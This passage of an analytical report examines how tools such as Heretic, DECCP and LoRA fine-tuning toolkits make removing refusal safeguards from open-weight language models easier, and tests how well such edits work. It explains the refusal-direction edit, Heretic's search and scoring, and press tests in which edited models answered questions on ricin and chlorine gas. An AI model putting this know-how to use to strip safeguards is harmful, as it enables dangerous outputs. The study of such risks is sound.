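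Much of this disagreement is about checkable facts. If publication made little difference, most of the accounts that released edited models after April 2024 should belong to people who were already releasing uncensored fine-tunes. If it reached new people, many accounts should have no such history. The 10a Labs survey is suited to testing this because it covers January 2024 to March 2026 and sorts models by technique. Accounts that used the interpretability software behind these notebooks released an average of 3.5 models each, compared with 2.1 for accounts that fine-tuned on data without refusals. So the edit was easier to repeat, but these averages don't show whether the people repeating it were newcomers.

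In November 2025, a new program reduced removing a model's safeguards to one command. The method had been public for a year and a half, so the program added no new knowledge about refusal. 10a Labs estimates that the number of accounts producing original uncensored models still grew from about 640 to more than 1,055 in under five months, and that monthly output rose from about 89 models to about 338. An average of about 29 new producers appeared per month in the 22 months before the program, compared with about 92 per month afterwards. These figures are approximate because they rely on an AI model's classification of online repositories, but the increase is large.

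This supports the reply, since ease alone drew in people whom the published method had not. It also makes the April post somewhat less important, because packaging the method seems to have drawn in far more people than describing it did.

More producers does not necessarily mean more harm. 10a Labs found that the number of applications built on uncensored models began to climb in mid-2025, about when such models became easier to install and months before production jumped. Developers may care more about convenient downloads than about how many edited models exist. Determining whether publication caused harm would require cases in which someone misused an abliterated model and could not have done the same with a fine-tuned model available in 2023. Such cases are hard to collect when the models run on private machines.

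## Automatic tools that replaced expert tuning

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German mathematician and software developer who lived in India, wrote Heretic and published its code for free in November 2025. The program makes the same kind of edit that Arditi and colleagues had described a year and a half earlier, but it also makes the difficult choices that a person used to make. Before Heretic, people almost always made such edits by hand and one at a time, according to *Investigan muerte de creador alemán de Heretic en Bhopal, India* (2026), a report from the news aggregator HeadTopics.

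### Searching instead of choosing

Someone who edits a model by hand has to pick a refusal direction from many candidates, decide which layers to change, and decide how strongly to change them. The strength is adjustable because nobody has to subtract the whole of the direction. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, writes the edit with an extra number, α, in front of the part to be removed:

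W′ = W − α r rᵀ W

The edit is applied in full when α is 1 and removes half as much when α is one half. In the earlier example, the full edit turned the medicine activation (5, 0) into (3.2, −2.4). The half-strength edit turns it into (4.1, −1.2), which keeps more of the medicine value but leaves 1.5 of the original 3 units along the refusal direction. A weaker edit does less damage but may leave the model refusing.

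These choices also affect one another. A strong edit to a few layers can have much the same effect as a weak edit to many, so settling the layers first and the strength afterwards can miss the best combination. Testing every combination is also impractical. Suppose a model has 30 layers and the strength has ten possible values. The direction could come from any layer, and the edit could cover any of 465 unbroken runs of layers. That makes 139,500 versions, which would take more than three months to test at a minute each.

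An expert chooses the settings by experience and rules of thumb. Heretic tries a few dozen versions and uses the early results to choose later ones. It does this with Optuna, a general-purpose search library that machine-learning engineers use for tuning. The search method sorts the versions it has tried into better and worse ones, looks for settings that are common among the better and rare among the worse, and tries something similar next. Nothing in the method is specific to refusal, and the same library could tune a spam filter.

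The program compares edited models using two scores. It gives each model a set of harmful requests and counts the refusals by looking for stock phrases. That count alone would favor an edit that reduces a model to gibberish, as one of Reblitz-Richardson's edits to gpt-oss-20b did. So the program also measures drift, or how much the edited model differs from the original on harmless requests. If the edit changed only refusal, both models would answer those requests the same way.

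The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. A language model does not settle on a next word straight away. It first gives every possible word a probability. With P for the original model's probabilities and Q for the edited model's, the divergence is:

D = Σ P(i) ln (P(i) / Q(i))

The sum runs over every possible word i. Suppose the original model, asked to name a fruit, begins with "apple" 80 percent of the time and "banana" 20 percent, and an edit changes these figures to 60 and 40. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. It would be zero if the edit had changed nothing, and about 1.36 if the edit had lowered "apple" to 10 percent and raised "banana" to 90. Young treats values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1 as a significant shift.

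The two scores pull against each other. The figures in this table are invented, but they show the kind of choice the program faces.

| Version of the edit | Refusals out of 100 harmful requests | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 97 | 0 |
| Light | 45 | 0.03 |
| Medium | 14 | 0.08 |
| Heavy | 11 | 1.20 |
| Badly placed | 52 | 0.60 |

The program can discard the badly placed edit because the light edit beats it on both scores. Choosing among the others involves a tradeoff, since each further drop in refusals adds some drift. The heavy edit removes only three more refusals than the medium one but causes fifteen times the drift, so a sensible compromise lies near the medium edit.

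Labonne had done this part by eye, with no score for damage. Arditi and colleagues' preprint code checked for damage automatically. Heretic also searched over the layers and the strength, and put the whole process into one program that other people could run.

An automatic search takes longer than a single edit because it has to make and test dozens of them. Young timed Heretic on eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory, and it took between 33 and 109 minutes per model. A tool that made the edit in a single pass took about two minutes. For most people, leaving a computer to run for an hour is easier than learning how a model's layers work.

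The search is limited by its two scores, which are both rough. A reply that opens with a warning and then answers in full can count as a refusal. The drift score, as Young measured it, covers only the first word or word fragment of each reply, so it will miss a model that starts a sum correctly and then makes mistakes. One of Young's models lost much of its ability to do school arithmetic at a fairly modest drift. The search also returns the best version it tried, even if that version is poor. For two of the eight models, the best versions Heretic found had drifted by more than 1.6 and still refused 42 and 54 of 100 requests.

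### What the user no longer had to know

Heretic's project page, as quoted by Futurism, advertised that the tool removes "censorship" from a model "completely automatically" and without expensive further training. Users therefore do not need detailed knowledge of the model's internal structure, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu* (2026), a Turkish technology report.

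The claim seems fair as far as knowledge of the method goes, since a person can run the search without having heard of an activation. Heretic also reduced the need to write code, which had been the obstacle for anyone who wanted to edit a model other than the one in Labonne's tutorial. It ran on all 16 models that Young tried, including one whose internal design differs from the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Data had stopped being much of an obstacle in 2024, and Young used requests from Labonne's two ready-made sets to measure refusals and drift.

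"Completely automatically" describes what happens after the program starts. Before that, the user has to install it and the software it depends on, choose a model, check that the model fits on the machine, and download files that may run to tens of gigabytes. People who do this every week forget how much they had to learn. An error message about a graphics driver can stop someone who has never typed a command, and the automatic search doesn't fix setup problems like that.

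Heretic lowered the skill needed for the edit from a practitioner's to a tool user's for a wide range of models. End users could not make the edit themselves, but they could download models that tool users had edited. Tool users still had to judge whether an edited model was worth having. The program reports refusals and drift at the end, and a user who does not know what drift measures will probably look only at refusals.

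### The other tools

By the end of 2025, several programs could remove a model's safeguards, and they were built for different purposes. Young compared Heretic with three others. FailSpy's 2024 library lets researchers explore refusal directions layer by layer. It ran on five of the 16 models because the interpretability software it depends on did not support the rest. DECCP was made to remove censorship from Chinese models. It processes a model in compressed pieces, which cuts the graphics memory needed from the 16 to 24 GB that other approaches use to less than 8 GB, an amount many gaming computers have. It ran on 11 models. ErisForge wraps a model's layers in code that alters the activations as the model runs. It can add the refusal direction as well as remove it, which suits experiments on how refusal works, and it ran on nine models. Some of the missing results are for pairings Young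 did not test. Of the four tools, only Heretic searched over versions of the edit, although DECCP chose its layers automatically. Young ran each tool only once per model, on its recommended settings, and included no model larger than 14.8 billion parameters.

### The Financial Times test

On 25 May 2026 the Financial Times reported a test it ran with Noam Schwartz's company, Alice. The Irish Times carried the same article as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 "in less than 10 minutes without any specialist hardware". The edited model then answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. The article also describes an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 that answered a question about releasing chlorine gas in a crowded room, wrote code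 to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

The ten-minute claim is hard to accept as it stands. The official Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, and the article gives neither the size of the model that the newspaper edited nor the machine it used. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up about 140 GB. Compressed to a quarter of that, they still need 35 GB, more memory than most laptops have. In Young's tests, Heretic took 33 minutes on a data-centre card to process an older Llama with 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 is almost nine times as large, so a search of the same length would take nearly five hours if the time grew in proportion.

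A full search of the full-size model on an ordinary computer in ten minutes is therefore not credible. The newspaper may have edited a smaller model that carried the Llama 3.3 name. It may have rented a powerful machine by the hour, which anyone with a payment card can do, and meant only that it had not bought special hardware. It may also have run a very short search on a large machine, since Neel Nanda had said in 2024 that a single edit to a 70-billion-parameter model took minutes.

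If the model was smaller, it would contain less knowledge, so its answers on weapons would be less useful. If the user rented a machine, they would have needed some money, an account with a computing provider and the knowledge to set the machine up. If the search was short, the edit would be cruder. In each case the user would still have removed the safeguards, and more easily than in 2024, but the phrase "without any specialist hardware" would omit a limitation or a requirement.

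Later accounts also added to the claim. Startmag, an Italian business site, wrote that the test had needed only a few lines of code. The law firm Akerman, in a warning to clients, reported that Heretic could strip "all safety protections" from open-weight models in under ten minutes on "a standard laptop". The newspaper reported neither the laptop nor the removal of all protections. Young's results contradict the word "all", since between 2 and 54 refusals out of 100 remained. Futurism attributed the altered Gemma 3 to Heretic, but the original article does not connect that model with any particular tool.

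The test showed that people outside an AI laboratory could use a free program to make a well-known model answer requests it had previously refused. Google did not dispute that this can happen, and told the newspaper that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

The test is weak evidence about novices. The article does not state who ran the program, what they already knew, or how much Alice's staff helped them. It also does not state whether the ten minutes included installing the software and downloading the model, or whether earlier attempts had failed. One success shows that a result is possible, but gives almost no indication of how often a beginner working alone would get it.

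Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, told the newspaper that removing safeguards used to take "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now "much easier for the average person". Removal has clearly become easier, but the average person has never installed a command-line program. To learn how many people could do this, we would have to ask a few dozen volunteers with no programming background to try it on their own computers, without help, and count how many finished. It would also help to record where the others got stuck.

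The test also does not measure competence. The newspaper reported that the edited model responded to the question about ricin, but not whether the answer was correct.

### The developer's own figures

Nearly all the figures on how widely Heretic is used come from Weidmann. He told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models since its release, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. By November he put downloads at more than 100 million on Hugging Face alone, the largest website for sharing models, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot* (2026). That article, which summarises a German report, also calls Heretic the most used tool of its kind.

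Weidmann had reason to be proud of large numbers, but they could still be accurate. The count of models is the easier figure to check because most of the models are on a public website. It looks high compared with the 10a Labs survey, which found about 338 original uncensored models a month across all techniques, a rate that would give about 2,000 in six months. Production may have kept rising after the survey ended in March, or Weidmann may have counted repackaged copies that the survey left out.

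Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use these models. One enthusiast may download ten versions of a model to compare them, and automated systems fetch files without anyone reading the output. But a single download can also be built into an application with thousands of users. The 13 million downloads across 3,500 models average about 3,700 per model, though a few popular models probably account for most of the total.

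Weidmann also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. This is again his own account, and he knew the program best and was presumably waiting for the model. A beginner would have taken longer, but that hardly matters for the spread of stripped models, because only one person has to be quick. If the figure is right, a developer can expect the version with trained refusals to be the only one in circulation for about 90 minutes.

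Heretic also gained uses beyond its original purpose. Version 2.0, which Weidmann released in early November 2026, added a new way of editing models and options to reduce repetition, padding and flattery in their replies. Many people with no interest in forbidden subjects would like a less flattering chatbot, and anyone who installed the program for that reason could also use it to remove refusals.

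### What closing the project changed

On 28 November 2026 Weidmann posted a farewell message, announced that he was ending development, and archived the project's code repository. He named no successor and suggested that users gather on chat platforms and decide for themselves how to continue. According to DonanımHaber, he argued in the message that control over one's own AI model would become a matter of freedom of thought. Police found Weidmann dead at his home the next day.

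Archiving makes a repository read-only, so nobody can add code or report faults there, but anyone can still read and copy its contents. HeadTopics reported that the latest version, 2.1.0, remained publicly available under the AGPL, an open-source licence that lets people change a program and republish it if they share their changes on the same terms. Anyone can therefore start a fork, a copy developed separately from the original. GitHub, which hosts the repository, had already told the Financial Times that it does not ban source code merely because someone could use it to develop malware. Weidmann never controlled the copies on people's own computers.

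Archiving therefore changed almost nothing for every model that Heretic could already edit, but it matters more for new models. Developers keep changing how their models are built, and the general software that Heretic relies on changes several times a year, so a program that nobody updates gradually stops working on recent models. FailSpy's library, for example, popularised the technique in 2024, but by the time of Young's comparison it could not load either of the Qwen3 models, which were among the newest in the set.

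When a tool falls behind like this, it needs new code, and the people most affected are those who cannot write it. A practitioner can patch the program for a new model in an afternoon, perhaps less, while other users have to wait for somebody else to do it. If no fork attracted a maintainer, the skill needed to edit each new generation of models would gradually rise again towards the practitioner's level, though older models would stay as easy to edit as before.

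That would take a surprising lack of interest, since more than 43,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is roughly like bookmarking it, and a fork needs only one or two competent volunteers. The search method came from a general-purpose library, the edit came from a published paper, and at least one of the other tools already worked on most of the models Young tried. Weidmann's departure may still slow support for new models, because he had kept the search method and the edit together in one program and, by his own account, had it ready for a new model within 90 minutes.

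## How well a one-command edit works, and whether its user can tell

When Weidmann proposed a new editing method for Heretic, he wrote that refusals were usually quite easy to remove from older models, but that the original edit, subtracting a refusal direction, "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. If he was right, the one-command edit would work less well on each new release, and a good result would again require someone who understands the models.

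Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, ran what seems to be the first independent test of this claim, with mixed results. The study also checked the scores that such programs report to their users, which bears more directly on what a beginner can do.

### Five pairs of models

Young used five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and those in the fifth had 7 and 4 billion.

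Heretic edited every model in several ways. Most of the edits were direction-based, meaning they find one or more refusal directions and subtract them, as Arditi and colleagues did. The other used Weidmann's new method, which Young calls an optimisation-based edit. It adjusts some of the weights, without looking for a direction, until the model processes harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones, while trying not to change how it processes the harmless ones.

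For each model, Heretic tried 100 versions of the edit, and Young kept the one with the fewest refusals among those whose drift was 0.1 or less. Young then tested the edited model on 972 harmful requests held back from the search, because a version can do well by luck on the requests used to choose it. Forty-four of the 972 turned out to match requests in the collection used for the search, so Young also calculated the results without them.

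A separate language model, WildGuard, classified each answer as a refusal or not. The unedited models refused between 56 and 90 percent of the requests. After editing, residual refusal, the share of requests a model still refuses, ranged from less than 1 percent to 90 percent. The highest figure came from an edit that had no effect.

After direction-based edits, the newer model in a pair had a refusal rate between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than the older model's. After the optimisation-based edit, the difference ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

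### Why this is not a trend

Removal did not get steadily harder in Young's tests, since none of the four larger pairs had a newer model that kept more refusal under every edit. In the pair with the 37-point increase, the optimisation-based edit worked about equally well on both models, as Weidmann had described. In another pair, it was the optimisation-based edit that did much worse on the newer model.

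Some newer models also refused more requests before editing, which complicates the comparison. In one pair, the older model originally refused 56 percent of the requests and the newer one 74 percent. Direction-based edits reduced these rates to 14 and 13 percent on average. Removal was therefore no harder on the newer model if judged by the refusals that remained, and easier if judged by the size of the drop, which was 60 points for the newer model and 41 for the older one.

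The result can also depend on who wrote the test. Young compiled 200 of the requests himself, all for malicious code, and took the other 772 from public collections. In one pair of models, after direction-based edits, the newer model refused 49 percentage points more of the code requests than the older one did, but 7 points fewer of the public ones. Averaging all 972 requests gives a 5-point increase, which represents neither group well.

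Results also depend on chance. Heretic's search begins with random versions of the edit, so a second run tries different versions and can settle on a different one. Young ran each of the ten searches on the smallest pair of models twice. Residual refusal changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. Under the optimisation-based edit, the newer model kept 14 points more refusal than the older one in the first run but no more in the second.

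The study's biggest weakness is that Young searched only once for each edit of the eight larger models. To estimate how much of each difference could be chance, he used the run-to-run variation from the smallest pair, which he modelled in two ways. Only the 37-point increase could be distinguished from chance both ways, and that result depends on using the best estimate of the variation rather than the highest plausible one.

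The results also depend on WildGuard, an automatic judge whose decisions nobody checked by hand and which nobody has validated on the answers of edited models. With a second automatic judge, the largest increase was 32 points instead of 37, which is reassuring, although two judges can share the same mistakes. Each model also answered each request only once, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The results could differ in ordinary use for a model that sometimes refuses during its reasoning.

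The newer models differed from the older ones in size and internal design as well as in safety training, so even a solid difference would not show that developers had got better at teaching refusal. Young's budget was also modest. Other people had published eight edited versions of five of the same models, and four of these refused fewer requests than the best of Young's, in one case 1.4 percent against 14.0 percent. Measured over whole answers, these four differed more from their originals than the best of Young's versions did, but their average scores on tests of ability had moved by less than a point.

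The modest budget is realistic for a person running one command, who will mostly accept what the program returns. Young's figures suggest that this may be a model with hardly any refusals left or one that refuses almost as often as before. Skill still helps, though less than it did. Somebody who knows that results vary can run the search again, and somebody who understands drift can decide to tolerate more of it.

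### Counting refusals by their phrases

Someone who runs the one command relies on the program to report which of these outcomes they got. Heretic counts a reply as a refusal if any of 33 phrases appears in the first 100 tokens (words or fragments of words). Checking for phrases is quick, which matters because the search has to score a hundred versions of a model.

Young compared this count with WildGuard's decisions on the same answers from 42 edited models. Averaged across the models, the two differed by only half a percentage point, because differences in opposite directions largely cancelled out. For a single model they typically differed by 7 points in either direction, and for 25 of the 42 the gap was too large to put down to chance. Someone who has edited one model therefore can't use the average to judge how closely the two agree on that model.

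The program can mislead in both directions. It counts full answers that open with a warning as refusals, and it counts a reply as compliance when the model declines in words missing from the list or wanders off the subject. Young had expected phrase counting to miss refusals, but when he ran it on whole answers instead of the first 100 tokens, it found 8 points more refusals than WildGuard did, mostly because long answers contain disclaimers further down.

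Young's 2025 comparison of four tools includes a similar check on 900 answers from six edited models. The models had answered 72.2 percent of the harmful requests according to the phrase count, and 95.7 percent according to a program trained to tell refusals from disclaimers. One model seemed to refuse half of the requests by the phrase count, but the trained program found no refusals from it. The comparison also relied on phrase counts when it reported that models edited with Heretic still refused 2 to 54 requests out of 100, so the true figures were probably lower for at least some of those models.

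The opposite error is worse for a beginner, because it looks like success. Young cites a report by a Heretic contributor in which phrase counting found 3 to 5 refusals per hundred requests and a language model acting as judge found more than 33. Nobody has reviewed that report, so it shows only that such a gap can occur. A user relying on the phrase count would think the edit had worked almost perfectly, though the model still refused about a third of their requests.

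Researchers compared such methods with human decisions on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Phrase matching scored lowest at 0.37, WildGuard scored 0.61 and the best judges scored about 0.81, so WildGuard might still be wrong where it disagrees with phrase matching. Phrase matching also seems to be less reliable on edited models. Its agreement with WildGuard, on the same scale, was 0.39 for those models and 0.73 for unedited ones.

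This may be partly because the search picks, out of a hundred versions, the one that uses the fewest listed phrases on a hundred practice requests. Some versions will do well on that measure without being more willing to answer. The edit that scored best on the program's own count was also the best on fresh requests in only seven of twelve sets of searches.

### Damage that the drift score misses

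Heretic's other score, drift, is meant to show the user whether an edit has harmed the model's abilities, although it covers only the first token of each reply. In the 2025 comparison, Young also gave some of the edited models ordinary ability tests, which can be used to check whether drift reflects such harm.

Only three models had scores from before and after editing. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, and mathematics scores fell most. Across these models and the three tools Young could compare, the change in the mathematics score ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. The largest loss took the share of problems solved correctly from about 71 to 52 percent. Models edited with Heretic lost 7.8 points on average, while those edited with the two single-pass tools lost less than 0.3. Heretic's automatic search therefore did not preserve the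 models' abilities any better, although the 18.8-point loss accounts for most of its average.

These are the three models after Heretic's edit:

| Model | Drift | Refusals counted, out of 100 | Change in mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 16 | −4.5 points |
| B | 0.32 | 16 | −0.2 points |
| C | 0.25 | 25 | −18.8 points |

Model B drifted furthest but had no loss that the test could detect, while Model A barely drifted and lost more than B. A user who judged the damage by drift score would have ranked the three models in the wrong order and had no reason to suspect that C had lost a good part of its arithmetic ability. Chatting with C might not have revealed the loss either, since its scores for general knowledge and common sense had each fallen by only about 1.5 points.

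Mathematics is a sensitive test because mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will solve a ten-step problem about 90 percent of the time. If an edit lowers the figure for each step to 96 percent, the model will solve the problem only about 66 percent of the time. This can happen without any change to the first word of the answer. The same would presumably apply to other tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as writing a long program.

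Young tested only three models and ran each tool once. The 2026 study is much larger and found less damage. Across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and coding, the 42 edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points on average, so most users would have ended up with a model about as able as the original. But drift still didn't show which models had become less able, as its correlation with the change in ability was −0.03. A broader measure, which compares the original and edited models over whole answers instead of the first token, did track the damage to some extent (−0.48).

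Young corrected one edit because some models rescale their layers' output, which lets part of the refusal direction through. The corrected version caused the two largest losses in the study. In one model, it cut residual refusal by a further 20 points and kept drift within the limit of 0.1, but the model's average score on the five tests fell by 21 points, and its score on one coding test fell by 53. This was still an improvement by the two measures that guide a search like Heretic's, few refusals and little drift.

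### Answering and answering well

Tests of mathematics and general knowledge show whether an edit has damaged a model, but not whether the model gives good answers to the requests it used to refuse. Those answers are presumably what the user wanted from the edit, but their quality is hard to measure because an expert has to mark them.

Isaac David and Arthur Gervais got around this in *Ablating Safety* (2026) by testing computer security, where legitimate tasks look much like forbidden ones. They gave three small models 30 defensive tasks, such as repairing faulty code and working out which weakness a software patch had fixed, along with 10 requests that no model ought to help with. Erasing the refusal direction while the models ran raised their average score on the security tasks from 0.46 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. It also raised the share of forbidden requests they went along with from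 0.10 to 0.47, or from about 3 answers in 30 to 14.

The edit made the models much more compliant but hardly any better at security, raising their score only from 0.46 to 0.50. They seem to have lost most of their marks to wrong answers. Before the edit, they refused only 17 percent of the security tasks. If a refusal scored nothing, they averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted, so attempting every task at that standard would have raised their overall score only to about 0.55. The gain may also have little to do with refusal, because erasing a random direction cut refusals on these tasks by the same amount as the edit, from 17 to 11 percent. In an earlier trial on part of the same test, the three models' scores fell.

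Fine-tuning on 240 examples of security work did raise the models' score, to 0.87, while their compliance with forbidden requests stayed close to its starting level, at 0.13. The examples and the test covered the same kinds of task, so the gain may be narrower than it looks. Still, it fits the idea that editing out refusals can only expose ability the models already have.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. Its models had only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers altered the activations rather than the weights. Their measure of unsafe compliance was also crude, because it flagged any answer that did not refuse and described a procedure, whether or not the procedure was correct. The refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model block access to far more knowledge, so removing them may expose more.

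Size seems to matter in the same way for code. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of code-writing models of three sizes, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and asked them to put security holes into safe programs. Refusals fell to zero or nearly zero at every size. At least 95 percent of what the largest model wrote after the edit was valid code, compared with none before, when it had refused every request. Carleo and colleagues point out that this comparison therefore measures compliance, not the quality of the code. According to Young, who summarises the work, the models' success at the task depended on their size.

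Wrong answers are a particular danger when a model has been pushed past its refusals by the wording of a request, a technique known as jailbreaking. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the effect without having to judge recipes for bombs. They taught models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, used eight known methods to get past the refusals, and marked the answers against the answer key. Because they also knew how the models had scored before learning to refuse, they could calculate the share of accuracy that each method cost:

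tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Accuracy was measured only on the questions that the model answered, so refusals did not lower it. The worst method reduced accuracy by up to 92 percent. One 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 94 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. After one method cut its accuracy by 91 percent, it got only about 8 percent of the questions it answered right.

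How often a method got past the refusals did not indicate how much accuracy the model lost. Nikolić and colleagues give an example in which the model had to work out how much more one worker earned than another after a series of raises. It reasoned in detail and answered 7 kilograms of goods, when the correct answer was 20. A reader who could not do the sum would not have been able to tell from the style of the reply that it was wrong.

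The high taxes came mainly from methods that rewrite or translate the request, which someone who edits the weights doesn't need to do. Fine-tuning the models to answer again, the study's closest equivalent to a permanent weight edit, largely preserved their accuracy. So these results don't show that abliterated models answer badly, and Young's tests of ability suggest that most of them answer ordinary questions about as well as before. Refusals and accuracy still need to be measured separately in these models, because even an accurate count of refusals doesn't show whether the answers are right.

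Young's own data suggest the same. Among the larger edited models' answers that WildGuard did not class as refusals, a harmful-content classifier labeled about 75 percent harmful. The remaining quarter neither refused nor provided what was requested, and a tool that counts only refusals would score them as successes.

### How much of the judging a program now does

The fifth input, judgement of the result, covers whether the model still refuses, whether the edit has damaged it, and whether its answers are any good. Heretic's refusal count roughly measures the first. It is good enough to guide a search, and it would expose a complete failure. In the case of the edit that achieved nothing, Heretic could not find a version that refused fewer than 98 of the 100 practice requests without drifting thirty times further than the limit allowed. An ordinary user would notice that failure without help.

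But recognising a refusal never took much expertise. Anyone can read thirty replies and see which ones decline to answer, and will probably judge their own model more accurately that way than the program's phrase count does. The program therefore replaces very little skill, but it saves a lot of time, because reading a hundred replies from each of a hundred versions would take a person far too long.

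Detecting damage does take skill, and the program gives a false sense of security. It reports a number for drift, but Young found no connection between that number and the model's loss of ability. Anyone who distrusts the number can run standard tests on the model before and after the edit, as Labonne did in 2024. A practitioner would know how to do this and might think of it. A tool user could perhaps follow instructions, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

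Young says a careful check would try at least two kinds of edit, run each search at least twice, and use fresh requests from several sources, two automatic judges, more than one limit on drift and proper tests of ability. A person would then read a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree, about a hundred for each pair of models, and another fifty on which they agree. The hard part is knowing that all this is necessary and interpreting the results when they conflict, rather than finding the computing time. On a data-centre graphics card, a full search of one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for the optimisation-based one. Young did not do all of this himself, since he ran most searches once and had no human reader.

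Neither of Heretic's scores measures how good the edited model's answers are, and better scores of the same kind would not either, so users must judge the answers themselves. A security researcher who asks about software can do this easily by running the code. Someone who asks for instructions in a subject they have never studied gets a fluent answer instead of a refusal, but has no means of checking it.

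## Fine-tuning toolkits and the skills they replaced

Fine-tuning is the older way of removing refusals. Unlike erasing a refusal direction, it can add knowledge to a model, but it needs example answers as well as requests. In early 2023 it also required someone who could write or adapt training code and, for a large model, a rack of expensive graphics cards. Since then, a cheaper training method and several free toolkits have removed most of the coding and much of the expense, but users still largely have to supply the examples themselves.

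### Training a small correction

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. It takes far more memory than running the model because, for each weight, the software must also store the change it is about to make and two running averages of earlier changes. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) puts the requirement for a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 GB, which would fill ten 80 GB data-centre graphics cards.

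In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft had already found a way to avoid most of this. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small correction to add to them. They suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself, so it can be described with far fewer numbers.

A school multiplication table shows how a big grid can be simple. The table from 1 to 10 has 100 entries, but anyone can rebuild it from the ten numbers along the top and the ten down the side. Changing those 20 numbers changes all 100 entries. A LoRA correction is several such tables added together, and the number of tables is its rank. In symbols, with W for the original matrix:

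W′ = W + BA

B holds the numbers down the sides of the tables, and A holds the numbers along the tops. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, low-rank adaptation at rank 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers. That is 0.78 percent of the 16,777,216 numbers in the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8, which would halve the figure to 0.39 percent.

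The original abliteration edit has the same form as a LoRA correction, with a rank of one, but it is calculated from the model's activations instead of learned from examples.

For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and the finished correction took up 35 MB. The frozen weights, stored at two bytes each, prevented them from going below 350 GB. Later researchers compressed these weights as well. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) needed 70 to 80 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight, and estimated that half a byte would reduce this to about 35 GB. These reductions cut the number of cards needed from ten to one.

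The small correction also seems to work about as well as full training. Hu and colleagues tested one model on eight language tasks, and it averaged 91.1 when they trained all 1.5 billion parameters and 91.3 when they trained 4.7 million with LoRA.

LoRA reduced the computing power a person needed to fine-tune a model, but it slightly increased the knowledge they needed, because they also had to choose a rank and decide which of the model's matrices to adapt.

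### What the toolkits package

Hu and colleagues published code for LoRA for programmers to build into their own software. The programmers still had to load the model, put the examples into the format it expected, run the training, recover from crashes and save the result. Toolkits do these chores. The three best known, Axolotl, LLaMA-Factory and Unsloth, are all free, and each makes a different part of the job easier.

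Axolotl replaces the programming with a configuration file that specifies the model, the examples and the details of the training. Labonne used it in 2024 to repair his abliterated model, with the file of more than fifty settings described earlier. Users don't have to write code, but they still have to know what the settings mean or copy a file that works. Copying is common, and it lowers the skill needed because everyone who downloads the file can rely on one practitioner's judgement about the settings.

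LLaMA-Factory adds a graphical interface, which *LlamaFactory* (2024) describes as a web page where users can fine-tune and test more than 100 models "without coding efforts". *Fine-Tuned Language Models for Domain-Specific Summarization and Tagging* (2025), which used the toolkit to train models to summarise and label documents, calls it accessible to non-technical users. Both descriptions come from people who already knew how to fine-tune a model. Newcomers are no better able to choose settings such as rank in a form than in a configuration file, but the form supplies default values that are often good enough for a simple job.

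Unsloth mainly saves memory and time. Its developers rewrote the slowest calculations in fine-tuning, and they publish ready-made notebooks that run on free online computers. Volkov used Unsloth's code in the experiments described below, one of which ran on the free version of Google's notebook service.

Hosted services take away more of the work, because a company does the training on its own machines. Qi, Zeng and colleagues studied one such service in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). OpenAI offered it for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights it never published. Customers needed to know little, because they uploaded their examples and could control only one setting, the number of times the training went through them.

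| Input | Axolotl | LLaMA-Factory | Unsloth | OpenAI's hosted service, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the method | Partly, if users copy a working file | Partly, through default settings | Partly, through worked notebooks | Nearly all |
| Code | Yes | Yes, with a web page instead of files | Most of it | Yes |
| Data | No | No | No | No |
| Computing power | No | No | Needs less of it | Yes, for a fee |
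| Judgement of the result | No | Can run tests, which the user must interpret | No | No |

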